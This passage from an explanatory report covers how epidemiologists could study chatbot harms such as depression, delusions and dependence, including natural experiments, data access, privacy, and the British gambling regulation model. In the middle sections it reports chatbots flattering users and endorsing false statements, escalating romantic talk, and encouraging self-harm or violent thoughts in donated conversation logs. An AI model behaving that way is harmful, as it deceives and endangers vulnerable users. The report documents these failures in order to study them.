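0.37 × (−0.08) + 0.63 × 0.05 ≈ 0

A positive association as weak as 0.05 among the missing people is quite plausible, so the correction gives only limited reassurance.

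### An exposure that differs for every user

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) argues that epidemiologists also need better ways to describe exposure. It borrows a distinction from air pollution research, where ambient exposure is the pollution in a city's air and personal exposure is what one resident breathes in. Ambient exposure to AI comes from systems that affect people whether or not they choose to use them, such as software that ranks their news or assesses their insurance claims. Personal exposure is direct use, such as asking a chatbot for advice. For suicide, delusions and dependence, personal exposure probably matters much more.

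On one view, AI differs from other influences on health because it combines four properties. It generates new content, adapts to each user in real time, affects several areas of life at once, and changes through updates that users may not notice. Social media feeds have some of these properties, but they mostly select what other people have written.

These properties make it hard to satisfy the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which underlies most estimates of cause and effect. SUTVA requires that everyone who counts as exposed receives the same treatment, and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome.

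A 20-milligram tablet is roughly the same exposure for everyone who takes it, but two hours a day with ChatGPT is not, because the chatbot may challenge one user and flatter another, and model updates can change its behavior further. A study can still estimate an average effect, but that average may not apply to a different mix of users.

The second requirement fails if a teenager starts spending evenings with a companion chatbot and stops seeing a friend who has never used one. Both may become lonelier, and a researcher who compares users with non-users would then underestimate the harm because the friend counts as a non-user.

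Parikh and colleagues outline a study of chatbots and depression in adolescents:

| Element | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Participants | Aged 13 to 17, with no earlier diagnosis of depression |
| Exposure | Chatbot use over 12 months, from self-reports and app-usage logs |
| Outcome | A score of 11 or more on the PHQ-A, the adolescent version of the PHQ-9, or a clinical diagnosis |
| Confounders | Mental health at the start, socioeconomic status, social media use, relationships with peers |
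| Analysis | Methods for an exposure that varies over time |

The last row addresses a problem that ordinary adjustment can't solve. Suppose a girl becomes lonely in March, uses a chatbot more in April, is lonelier still in May partly as a result, and uses it even more in June. Her loneliness in May is a confounder for her use in June, but it is also an effect of her use in April. Adjusting for it would remove part of the harm from the estimate, while ignoring it would leave the confounding in place. One solution, a marginal structural model, gives more weight to people whose use was unusual for someone in their situation. In the weighted data, loneliness no longer predicts who will use the chatbot more the next month, if the researchers have measured all the important confounders.

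Researchers should also exclude anyone who scores 11 or more at the start. Many depressed teenagers have never had a diagnosis, and one who joined with a score of 15 would count as a new case at the first follow-up.

### When exposure changes suddenly

Chatbot updates complicate a cohort study, but they can also provide a natural experiment, an event that changes some people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health. Researchers can then compare those people with people the event didn't affect. Parikh and colleagues suggest using changes to safety filters and new AI laws as natural experiments.

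| Event | Possible comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users of other chatbots | The update lasted only days |
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | ChatGPT users who had rarely used GPT-4o | Paying users got GPT-4o back for a time |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | Users just over 18 | Age checks are weak |
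| A chatbot goes offline for a few hours | The same hours in other weeks | Only immediate effects would show |
| A state restricts chatbots | States without such a law | Companies may change the product everywhere |

*M-CARE* (2026) reports that the April 2025 update led GPT-4o to flatter users and endorse plainly incorrect statements. The update would have been an ideal exposure to study if it had lasted longer, but OpenAI reversed it before harms that build over weeks were likely to develop.

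The switch in August probably changed users' exposure more lastingly. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested models for behaviours linked to delusions. The rate of attributing grand significance to something in the conversation was 45.1% for GPT-4o and 6.7% for GPT-5.4, a later model than the one that replaced GPT-4o. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after a backlash, so the most attached users could pay to keep using it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) calls the switch "a rare natural experiment", but it examines public reactions rather than users' health.

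State laws offer more comparisons, since legislatures act at different times. They introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Many of these laws may change exposure too little to have a measurable effect. California and New York require companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and to refer suicidal users to crisis lines (Oduro, *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, 2026). Illinois bans chatbots designed to provide therapy, but its residents can still discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot.

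### The day Replika changed

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide, without warning. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied this change by collecting 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023.

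After the change, the daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. It had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, so the rise was 12 points more than the season would explain. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group or period from the change of interest. Posts mentioning mental health problems increased from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%).

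The timing is strong evidence that the update upset people, because there is no other obvious reason for so many Replika users to become distressed in the same week. It doesn't show how many of them were ill. Posts per day quadrupled, so upset users may have started posting while contented users stayed quiet. In March, the company gave earlier users their old Replikas back, which would allow a further test. If the update caused the distress, there should have been less of it after that.

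The study also measured the harm of losing a feature, which is different from the harm of using a chatbot. Losing a feature could hurt people even if using the chatbot was also harming them. In the randomised trial reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI became less lonely.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, also used Reddit, but they studied people starting to use Replika. They examined posts by 3,451 users for a year before and after each first appeared in a Replika forum, and compared the changes with those in matched people who discussed other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all. The Replika users wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, and focused more on relationships with others.

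People chose when to start, so this is not a natural experiment. Someone who joins a Replika forum after a divorce would probably have written more about loneliness in any case, and matching on earlier posts can't correct for a divorce that happened after those posts were written. People may also have begun using the app months before their first post.

App reviews also show when users reacted. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) linked 210,840 reviews of Character.AI to the version of the app available at the time and found that some releases drew much more criticism than others. A bad review may only mean that the app kept crashing, not that the chatbot harmed the user.

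### A design for Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI's restriction is the most promising of the events in the table because it was sudden, has no planned end and affected one age group. From 25 November 2025, users under 18 could no longer have open-ended conversations with its characters. No study appears to have used the restriction yet to estimate health effects.

Researchers could compare users who were 16 or 17 on that date with users who were 18 or 19. They should keep everyone in their original group, because a 17-year-old who turned 18 in January would have regained access. The main outcome could be a depression score, measured several times in the six months before the change and the six months after. Sleep and time with friends would be useful secondary outcomes.

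The table gives invented average scores on a scale from 0 to 27.

| Age on 25 November 2025 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | 9.0 | 8.6 | −0.4 |
| 18–19 | 8.5 | 8.7 | +0.2 |

The difference-in-differences is −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6 points. The younger group's higher starting score doesn't affect this estimate. The method assumes that both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the restriction, which is doubtful if many of the older users had just left home for university. Researchers could check whether the scores moved in parallel before November, and whether a similar gap opened between 16–17- and 18–19-year-olds who had never used Character.AI.

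The main threat is that many minors may have kept their access. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's age enforcement as weak and notes that young people can sign up with a false age. Researchers who relied on the age listed on each account would count some 16-year-olds as adults, so they would need to get ages from another source.

Suppose 60% of the minors stopped having open-ended chats, while 10% of the older group stopped for other reasons. The restriction therefore made 50% of the minors stop, and the effect on each of them was −0.6 / 0.5 = −1.2 points. If individual changes in score have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, detecting the 0.6-point difference takes about 1,270 people in each group. If weak age checks meant the restriction made only 25% of the minors stop, the difference would shrink to 0.3 points and the study would need about 5,080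 people in each group.

Some of those who stopped would have moved to another chatbot, so the surveys should ask about use of all chatbots. Others would have grieved for a favourite character, as the Soulmate users did. Repeated surveys would help separate this grief from the benefits of stopping, since grief should fade over the months while any benefit from better sleep or more time with friends should last.

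The biggest practical obstacle is that the restriction is already a year old. Teenagers can't accurately recall how depressed they were in October 2025, so researchers would need existing health records or a survey that was already running then. But health records don't show who used Character.AI. If one in 20 people aged 16 or 17 used it and the restriction made half of those users stop, a 1.2-point improvement in each person who stopped would change the age group's average by only 0.03 points.

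## The data regulators and researchers would need

Character.AI has a record of which teenagers lost open-ended chats in November 2025, and hospitals have records of which teenagers sought help for depression. No one can link these records to find out whether the restriction helped. Most questions about chatbot harm have the same problem, because the companies have nearly all the information about exposure and almost none about health.

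The table lists the main kinds of data, with the most intimate at the bottom.

| Data | Who holds it | Sensitivity | What it would make possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and hours, by age and country | The company that runs the app | Low for users if the groups are large; some commercial value | Rates, such as cases per 100,000 users |
| Dated history of model versions, with the number of users on each | The company | Low for users; commercially sensitive before a launch | Linking a rise in reports to an update; natural experiments |
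| Counts of flagged conversations, with the classifier's definition and error rates | The company | Low as totals | Estimates of distress corrected for false alarms; comparisons between companies |
| Results of internal experiments | The company | Low for users; high commercially and in court | Estimates of what a design change causes |
| Conversation logs | The company, and any user who saves them | Very high | Confirming cases; seeing who introduced an idea |
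| Links between chatbot use and health records | No one: companies have the accounts, hospitals and insurers have the diagnoses | Highest | Finding out whether heavier users become ill more often |

Even the first row is hard to fill in, because companies count accounts, not people. One person may have two accounts, and a child may give a false date of birth. Company data also leave out people who don't use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on such data to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. In a survey they analysed, 73% of American adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree. Education is closely related to health, so researchers need surveys to show how users and non-users differ.

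The company that runs an app may not run the model behind it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) points out that many apps send their users' messages to a model on another company's servers. If an app uses a freely downloadable model, the model's developer may receive no data, and a regulator would have to request data from many small operators.

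Internal experiments may be the most undervalued source of data. A company that tries a less flattering model on 1% of its users will measure whether they come back, and could just as easily measure whether fewer of their conversations show signs of delusion. Such a randomised test would provide much stronger evidence than a survey, but the company might publish only favourable results. Regulators could require companies to register safety experiments before running them, as medical journals do for drug trials.

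### What a company can measure alone

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a company can learn from its own data. It pairs the 981-person trial with an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use, mostly in late 2024. OpenAI's researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, dependence and the use of pet names. No person read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the classifiers' labels. They also collected 4,076 survey responses and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months.

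Most of these heavy users rarely or never triggered any given classifier, but a few in the top tenth triggered one in more than half of their conversations. An ordinary survey would include hardly any of these people, whereas the company can find them in its own records.

But OpenAI's data had large gaps. The platform didn't record users' gender or their earlier experience with AI. When someone's conversations became more emotional over the three months, the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was the chatbot or something else in the person's life, such as a divorce. Although there were 3 million conversations, the researchers could compare what users said about themselves with what they did for only about 400 people, who had answered the survey and talked mainly in English, as the classifiers required.

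Company data can also point to the wrong cause. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. People who want an emotional conversation apparently tend to choose voice.

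OpenAI published the instructions for its classifiers, so other companies could run them on their own conversations. That would make figures from different companies more comparable. But outsiders still couldn't check how often the classifiers are wrong on real conversations, because they can't see the conversations.

### Published totals and secure environments

Publishing totals reduces users' privacy the least, though a table showing one suicidal 15-year-old in a small town might identify her to her neighbours. Merging small groups usually solves this. The bigger drawback is that regulators and researchers can use totals to answer only the questions the company decided to ask.

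In a secure research environment, approved researchers can analyse detailed records but can't copy them out, and staff check the results before releasing them. Statistics Denmark gives researchers access to national registers in roughly this way. With similar access to conversation logs, researchers could apply their own case definition and measure a classifier's false alarms for themselves.

The privacy risk is much higher because strangers could read the conversations. Removing names isn't enough, since anyone who knew a young medical professional whose brother had died three years earlier might recognise Ms A from her log. If the environment requires a second copy of the data, that copy could also leak.

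### Sending the question to the data

The FDA's Sentinel system uses health care organisations' billing information and electronic health records to study the safety of medical products, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*. Most of the records stay with the organisations, which convert them to a common format. If the FDA wants to know how many patients had a stroke within 30 days of starting a drug, Sentinel's operations centre writes one program and sends it to every organisation. They run it on their own computers and send back the results, normally as totals.

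Under the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, organisations send information about individuals only when a question requires it, and even then without names, street addresses or other direct identifiers.

Chatbot companies could answer a regulator's questions without releasing any conversations. A regulator might ask each company how many users aged 18 to 24 had talked to its chatbot for more than three hours after midnight on at least three nights in a week, before and after a particular update.

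Subtracting one answer from another can still reveal information about individuals. If one query returns a count of 12 suicidal users in a county and another returns 11 when excluding students at a certain school, the regulator learns that one of the 12 attends that school. The operator would need to record all queries and refuse any that would reveal such information when combined with earlier ones, or add small random errors to the answers.

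A larger problem is that Sentinel depends on linked records of exposure and illness, which chatbot companies don't have. An insurer that pays for a patient's tablets usually also pays for their hospital stays, so it can count strokes among people taking a drug. OpenAI has records of chatbot use but not of hospital stays. A version of Sentinel built on chatbot companies' data could therefore measure exposure in detail and still detect no illnesses.

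Researchers could ask volunteers for permission to link their chatbot use to their health records. The company and the hospital would use a shared secret key to convert each volunteer's identifying details into the same code. A third party would match the codes and receive hours of use and diagnoses, but no names or conversations. Detecting a doubling of a 1-in-10,000 risk would take about 470,000 volunteers, split evenly between heavy and light users. A trial would need as many people and would expose some of them to a suspected harm, which this study would not. Researchers would still have to account for confounding, and people who agree to share their psychiatric records may be unusual in other ways.

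### Logs that users donate

Users can also give researchers their conversations directly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from the 19 users whose delusional spirals Augustin and colleagues discuss. The researchers read samples, drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots said, and had a language model apply the codes to every message.

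Researchers can use logs to study sequences of messages, which totals would hide. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. This doesn't prove that romance kept people talking, since someone who is already absorbed may both express love and talk for longer. A count of flagged messages also wouldn't have shown how one participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

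The logs also show how chatbots respond to thoughts of self-harm or violence. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10% of these cases. For violent thoughts, the paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged them, 17% in the text and 33.3% in a chart. The higher figure is probably right, because it matches "a third" in the paper's introduction, and 17% is very close to the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

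By reading the messages, the researchers also found that the software made mistakes. They confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages it flagged as expressing violent thoughts, so 38% of the flags were wrong. That share would probably be higher among ordinary users, who presumably express such thoughts less often.

The sample leaves out most of the people a regulator would want to know about. Moore and colleagues recruited through a support group, news coverage and word of mouth, and kept only logs that were in English and showed signs of delusion. Only four participants gave their age and sex, and all four were between 30 and 55, so the study can't support conclusions about teenagers. People who are still deluded are unlikely to volunteer, and bereaved families may be locked out of their relative's account. The study also had no diagnoses, and the researchers couldn't identify the model used by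 nine participants.

Most importantly, the study has no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well. A company could help by inviting a random sample of heavy users to donate their logs. If it invited 100,000 and 2% agreed, researchers would have logs from 2,000 people, about 100 times as many as Moore and colleagues had. The donors would still be volunteers, but the company could report how they differed in age and hours of use from the people who declined.

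Users who donate their chat logs consent to sharing their own information, but the logs may also describe a partner's affair or a friend's illness, and those people haven't consented. A person who donates during a manic episode may regret it later, so donors need a way to withdraw. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details and won't release the logs in full. This protects the participants but prevents other researchers from checking how the messages were coded.

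### Legal routes in December 2026

The most promising law is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives researchers access to data from online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so researchers can't use the law to get ChatGPT data yet.

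From then on, Article 40(4) will allow vetted researchers to request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to minors and to users' mental well-being. They apply through a national regulator. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way of providing the data. Article 40(12) gives less formally vetted researchers access to publicly accessible data, which is of little use for studying private conversations.

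It is unclear whether these rights extend to ordinary chats. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's 159.1 million EU search users, while many conversations involve no web search. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging, which suggests a narrow reading. But companies must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may qualify as one. The answer matters because someone can develop a delusion over hundreds of messages without ChatGPT searching the web.

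The DSA will probably miss most companion apps because they have too few users. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users worldwide in 2025, according to Moore and colleagues, which is fewer than the DSA's threshold requires in the EU alone.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after release. Stein and colleagues cite it as an example of compulsory post-market reporting, but ordinary chatbots are not normally high-risk, so their makers have no such duty. The Act lets the Commission request information from makers of general-purpose models to check that they are complying with it, but this power does not give independent researchers any data.

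In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots. The agency can issue such orders without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, and can publish what it learns except for trade secrets. It doesn't appear to have published a report yet. Similar orders to social media companies in December 2020 led to a report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029, long after companies had replaced the models it describes.

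State laws provide even less data. California's yearly reports on crisis referrals will contain only totals. State attorneys general can demand internal documents when they investigate a company, but researchers normally see them only if they become public in court.

None of these laws gives a health agency a regular count of users. Stein and colleagues suggest as a model Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to supply data. Statistics offices normally keep each business's answers confidential, but a chatbot version would have to let a health regulator see how many users each product has.

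### The sale of Character.AI's chats

In October 2026 the company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put its business up for sale, including its users' conversations. The following month, 42 attorneys general objected. The sale covered private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that, according to the attorneys general, the data link each chat to a user's profile and include the risk scores Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. The attorneys general also say the company's privacy policy had told users it did not sell personal information.

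Character.AI's first proposed sale, for $10 million, placed no privacy limits on the buyer, a company formed the day before it bid (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The deal depended on a court order to transfer the chats without asking users for consent again (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The same buyer won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million, or about $1.50 per US account, which included the app and its AI models (*Character.AI Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company says that minors' accounts and data won't be part of the transfer. States were still objecting ahead of a court hearing (The News International, 2026, *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*).

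Anyone who wants companies to collect more safety data should take this risk seriously. When a company scores users' suicide risk to protect them, it also creates records that a stranger can buy. A privacy policy is weak protection if a court can let the data pass to a buyer who never agreed to it. Under Sentinel's stricter rules, a partner that obtains outside data to answer a safety question can't sell or reuse them for another purpose without specific authorisation. A law on chatbot data should bind future owners in the same way and set a date for deletion.

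If Character.AI destroys the minors' data instead of selling it, researchers will lose the usage records they would need to study the November 2025 restriction. Before doing so, the company could produce usage totals by age and month, which would preserve some of the evidence without keeping any conversations.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to information about health and sex lives, which many companion chats contain, but permits research and public health work with it, subject to safeguards. In the United States, the main health privacy law covers doctors and insurers but not ordinary chatbots, so the same information has much less protection when someone shares it with Character.AI than with a doctor. Some states have tried to narrow this gap. Washington, for example, requires a person's signed authorisation before a company sells their health data.

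Companies also object that the data would reveal trade secrets. Stein and colleagues accept that usage broken down by region or purpose could show competitors where the gaps in the market are. This is a reason to publish detailed figures late or in broad groups, but hardly a reason to withhold them from a regulator. OpenAI already announces how many weekly users it has, and its published classifier instructions show that a company can say what it is counting without giving away its model.

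A more serious objection is that users may say less, and lose a source of support, if they expect a regulator or a future buyer to read their messages. Many young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell nobody else, and some may have chosen a chatbot because it seemed private.

The data would also get worse. If a third of the users who would have mentioned suicidal plans kept quiet, OpenAI's figure for such users would fall by a third, although no fewer people were in danger. No one seems to have measured the size of this effect. It is probably small for published totals, since companies already scan conversations automatically, and larger if people outside the company can read the logs. Regulators should therefore ask for logs only when totals aren't enough to answer their question.

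### The smallest data set that gives a rate

A regulator can calculate a rate of illness without seeing conversations or linking accounts. Suppose a region has a million adults, 400,000 of whom use a chatbot in a typical month, and its hospitals ask every patient with a first psychotic episode whether they used one in the month before they became ill.

| | Adults | First episodes in a year | Rate per 100,000 |
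|---|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot in the past month | 400,000 | 120 | 30 |
| Did not | 600,000 | 150 | 25 |

The rate among users is 1.2 times the rate among non-users. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.53, so the difference could be due to chance. Combining data from ten such regions with the same results would narrow the interval to between 1.11 and 1.29. Before suspecting the chatbot, the regulator would also need to at least compare people of similar ages.

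The minimum data set is therefore quite small:

| Item | Source |
|---|---|
| New cases by month, age group and region, with the answer to the chatbot question and the product's name | Hospitals |
| Number of people who used each product, by month, age group and region | Companies |
| Dates of major model changes | Companies |
| Total population by age group and region | Census |
| Share of people who use more than one chatbot | A survey |

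The last item is easy to overlook. Suppose two companies each report 250,000 users in the region, and 100,000 people use both products. The true number of users is 400,000, but a regulator who added the companies' figures would get 500,000. The rate of psychosis would then appear to be 24 per 100,000 among users and 30 among non-users, and chatbots would seem to protect people from it. A survey asking people which chatbots they had used in the past month would prevent this mistake.

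## Harm reduction and the gambling precedent

A regulator that found more psychosis among chatbot users would still have to decide how to respond. Few people propose banning a product that hundreds of millions use for ordinary purposes. The main alternative is harm reduction, which means lowering the damage from an activity without requiring people to stop.

Harm reduction comes from drug policy. In the 1980s HIV spread quickly among people who shared needles. Prohibition aimed to keep drugs away from them, and many treatment programmes demanded abstinence, so people who kept injecting got little help. Amsterdam began handing out clean needles in 1984, and other cities followed. Someone who injected heroin with a clean needle was still addicted and could still overdose, but wouldn't catch HIV from the needle. More recently, every American state has made it easier to obtain naloxone, which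 reverses opioid overdoses, and researchers have linked these laws to a 9–11% fall in opioid deaths.

A harm reduction programme succeeds if fewer people die or fall ill, even if just as many use drugs. Decades of research on needle exchanges have generally found less disease without more drug use, although critics worry that such programmes make drug use seem acceptable. Needle exchanges have an advantage that chatbot measures may lack, because drug users don't want dirty needles. A companion chatbot's warmth may be both a danger and part of its appeal, which would make it harder to remove.

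### How Britain regulates gambling

Gambling is probably the closest precedent among legal products. People do it repeatedly, companies earn more when people gamble more, and a minority suffers serious harm. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, reported that 47% of British adults in 2025 had gambled in the past four weeks (*Commission publishes third annual Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, 2026). The figure was 27% excluding people who had only entered lottery draws.

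Under the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), online operators must monitor every account from the day it opens. They must consider at least seven things: the customer's spending, changes in that spending, time spent gambling, behaviour such as chasing losses, what the customer tells staff, use of tools such as deposit limits, and account problems such as failed payments.

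Suppose a man starts depositing money at 3 a.m., raises his deposit limit twice in a week and asks for a free bet after a big loss. The operator might first send him a pop-up about limits. If he carries on, it should phone him, then require him to set a spending limit, then impose a limit or a break itself, and finally close his account. If the warning signs are strong from the start, it must skip the early steps and stop offering him bonuses. It must also check whether its actions changed his behaviour.

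The weakness of making gambling companies responsible for stopping a customer is that they make money when he loses. The Gambling Commission found that many operators acted only when losses passed thresholds far above what most people can afford. One operator kept offering bonuses to a bereaved customer who had mentioned struggling with gambling.

Fixed thresholds leave operators less discretion. CMS's *Gambling Law Reform Tracker* describes planned financial risk assessments for customers aged 25 or over whose net deposits exceed £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days. The thresholds for younger customers are £750 and £2,000. The Gambling Commission's board has decided to introduce the assessments in stages, according to a July 2026 update listed among its *Blog posts*.

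Customers can also restrict their own gambling by setting a deposit limit with one operator or by registering with GAMSTOP, a free national scheme. Every licensed online operator must turn away registered customers for a period they choose, such as six months or five years.

The law also limits stakes. According to the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*, the maximum bet on an online slot game has been £5 since 9 April 2025, and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 since 21 May 2025. The UK government's *Government response to consultation on proposals for the introduction of a maximum stake* justifies the caps with evidence that high-stakes play carries particular risks. A cap slows losses but doesn't limit how many hours someone plays. On a game that keeps 5% of stakes, someone who makes 600 spins an hour loses an average of £150 an hour at £5 a spin, and £60 at £2.

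### Whether limits and self-exclusion work

There is less evidence for these measures than their popularity suggests. In a randomised trial with about 4,300 Finnish customers of an online gambling operator, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) found that prompting people to set a deposit limit did not measurably reduce their losses. Customers choose their own limits, and some set them too high to have any effect.

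Self-exclusion looks better, since reviews cited in *Gambling Behavior of Excluded Gamblers in a Multi-venue Exclusion System* found that people gambled less after excluding themselves. But people tend to sign up when their gambling is at its worst and they are unusually motivated to stop, so many would have cut back anyway.

Sweden has had a national self-exclusion scheme since 2019. Håkansson and Komzia (2023), in *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling*, surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year and found that 9% had excluded themselves. They note that many people get around self-exclusion, typically by using foreign gambling websites that aren't part of the scheme. Users interviewed for *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* still described major benefits, and some had signed up partly to prove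 to their families that they wanted to quit. The users asked for foreign operators to join the scheme and for more obstacles to resuming gambling when their exclusion ends.

Self-exclusion also reaches people whom treatment doesn't. Bennett, Spencer and colleagues report in *Gambling behaviour* that, in an NHS survey, a quarter of people with at least moderate-risk gambling had used some form of support, mostly tools such as blocking software. Only one participant in that group had ever used a specialist clinic or a peer support group.

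It is too early to judge the stake caps. The Gambling Commission expects the first findings from its evaluation by the end of 2026.

Another approach is to tell people how much gambling is relatively safe. Canada's Lower-Risk Gambling Guidelines, published in 2021, advise people to spend no more than 1% of household income a month, gamble on no more than four days a month and avoid regularly playing more than two types of game. Researchers based these limits on surveys showing the levels above which gamblers reported more harm. Exceeding a limit may not cause the harm, since people who have already lost control of their gambling also bet more money more often.

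Gambling can also cause harm before it becomes severe. Surveys measure severity with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), nine questions that give a score from 0 to 27. A score of 8 or more counts as problem gambling. Wardle (2026), in *GSGB*, describes research in which people with higher scores had lower well-being, with the steepest decline between scores of 1 and 3. A programme aimed only at problem gamblers would miss people in this low range. Chatbot use has no comparable thresholds, and the existing trials can't establish any because none assigned people to spend different amounts of time with a chatbot.

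### Two surveys with a sixfold difference

Official surveys give widely different estimates of how common problem gambling is. The table combines figures from Bennett and colleagues; SBC News (2026); LBC's *Half of British adults gambled in last month*; and *Three Experiments on the Causes of Differences in Estimates of Gambling* (Sturgis, Kuha and colleagues, 2025).

| Survey | Method | Score of 1 or more | Score of 8 or more |
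|---|---|---|---|
| NHS psychiatric survey, England, 2023–24 | Interviewer visits | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| NHS health survey, England, 2024 | Interviewer visits | 5% | 1% |
| Gambling Commission survey, Great Britain, 2023 | Online or on paper | 14.3% | 2.5% |

The difference matters in practice because operators must check that they contact at least as many customers as the problem gambling rate for their type of product implies. In the NHS psychiatric survey, 1.2% of online gamblers scored 8 or more, so an operator with 100,000 customers should contact at least 1,200 of them. If the true rate were six times as high, the operator should contact at least 7,200.

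Sturgis and colleagues ran three simultaneous randomised experiments on 2,952 members of a survey panel to find out why the surveys disagree. Half the invitations described a survey about betting, lotteries and games, and the rest described one about health, well-being and recreation. The response rate was the same, but people who received the gambling invitation were 4 percentage points more likely to report gambling in the past year. Online respondents were also 4.4 points more likely than telephone respondents to have a PGSI score of at least 1, which implies roughly 13% online and 8% by phone. The third experiment found no clear effect from using a longer list of gambling activities.

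Sturgis and colleagues estimate that mentioning gambling in the survey invitation and not using an interviewer could together add 5 to 6 percentage points to the share of people scoring at least 1. They conclude that about a third of the gap between the NHS psychiatric survey and the regulator's survey remains unexplained. But the gap is 9.9 points, so 40–50% of it is unexplained. We can also learn little from the experiments about the sixfold gap in problem gambling, because they compared only the share of people scoring 1 or more.

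They also do not show which survey is right. An invitation that mentions gambling may attract too many gamblers, while an interviewer's presence may make people hide their problems. In *Across the line*, Waugh, a critic of the regulator's survey, emphasises the invitation and questions whether the telephone result applies to the NHS data. The telephone result does exaggerate the interviewer's effect on those data, since most NHS participants filled in the gambling questions themselves. But 20% of those in the psychiatric survey asked the interviewer to fill them in, and relatives may have been in the room.

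The surveys agree much more closely on which products are risky. Wardle reports that the NHS health surveys and the regulator's survey both link online slots, online casino games and gaming machines to high scores. So a survey that gets the level wrong can still identify dangerous products, and it can detect a change if its method stays the same. The regulator also compares its results with outside records. Bryce (2026), in *Gambling Survey for Great Britain*, mentions a comparison of reported bingo visits with industry admissions data.

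Anyone planning a national survey of chatbot dependence should decide how to describe the survey and whether to use interviewers before the first wave. An invitation to a "survey about AI relationships" would probably attract people who have them, and those people might be less willing to admit it to an interviewer.

### Who pays and who measures

Until 2025, British gambling operators funded research and treatment through voluntary contributions. A compulsory levy now takes 1.1% of online operators' gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying winnings. Other businesses pay less, down to 0.1% for family entertainment centres. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, the levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. Half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. Public bodies decide how to spend the money.

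The change has disrupted existing services. SBC News (2026) reports that GambleAware, a charity that used to commission much of this work, has closed, and that other charities doubt the new system is sustainable. NHS England took over commissioning treatment in April 2026, according to its *Gambling Harms Treatment Programme*, while the government was dismantling NHS England.

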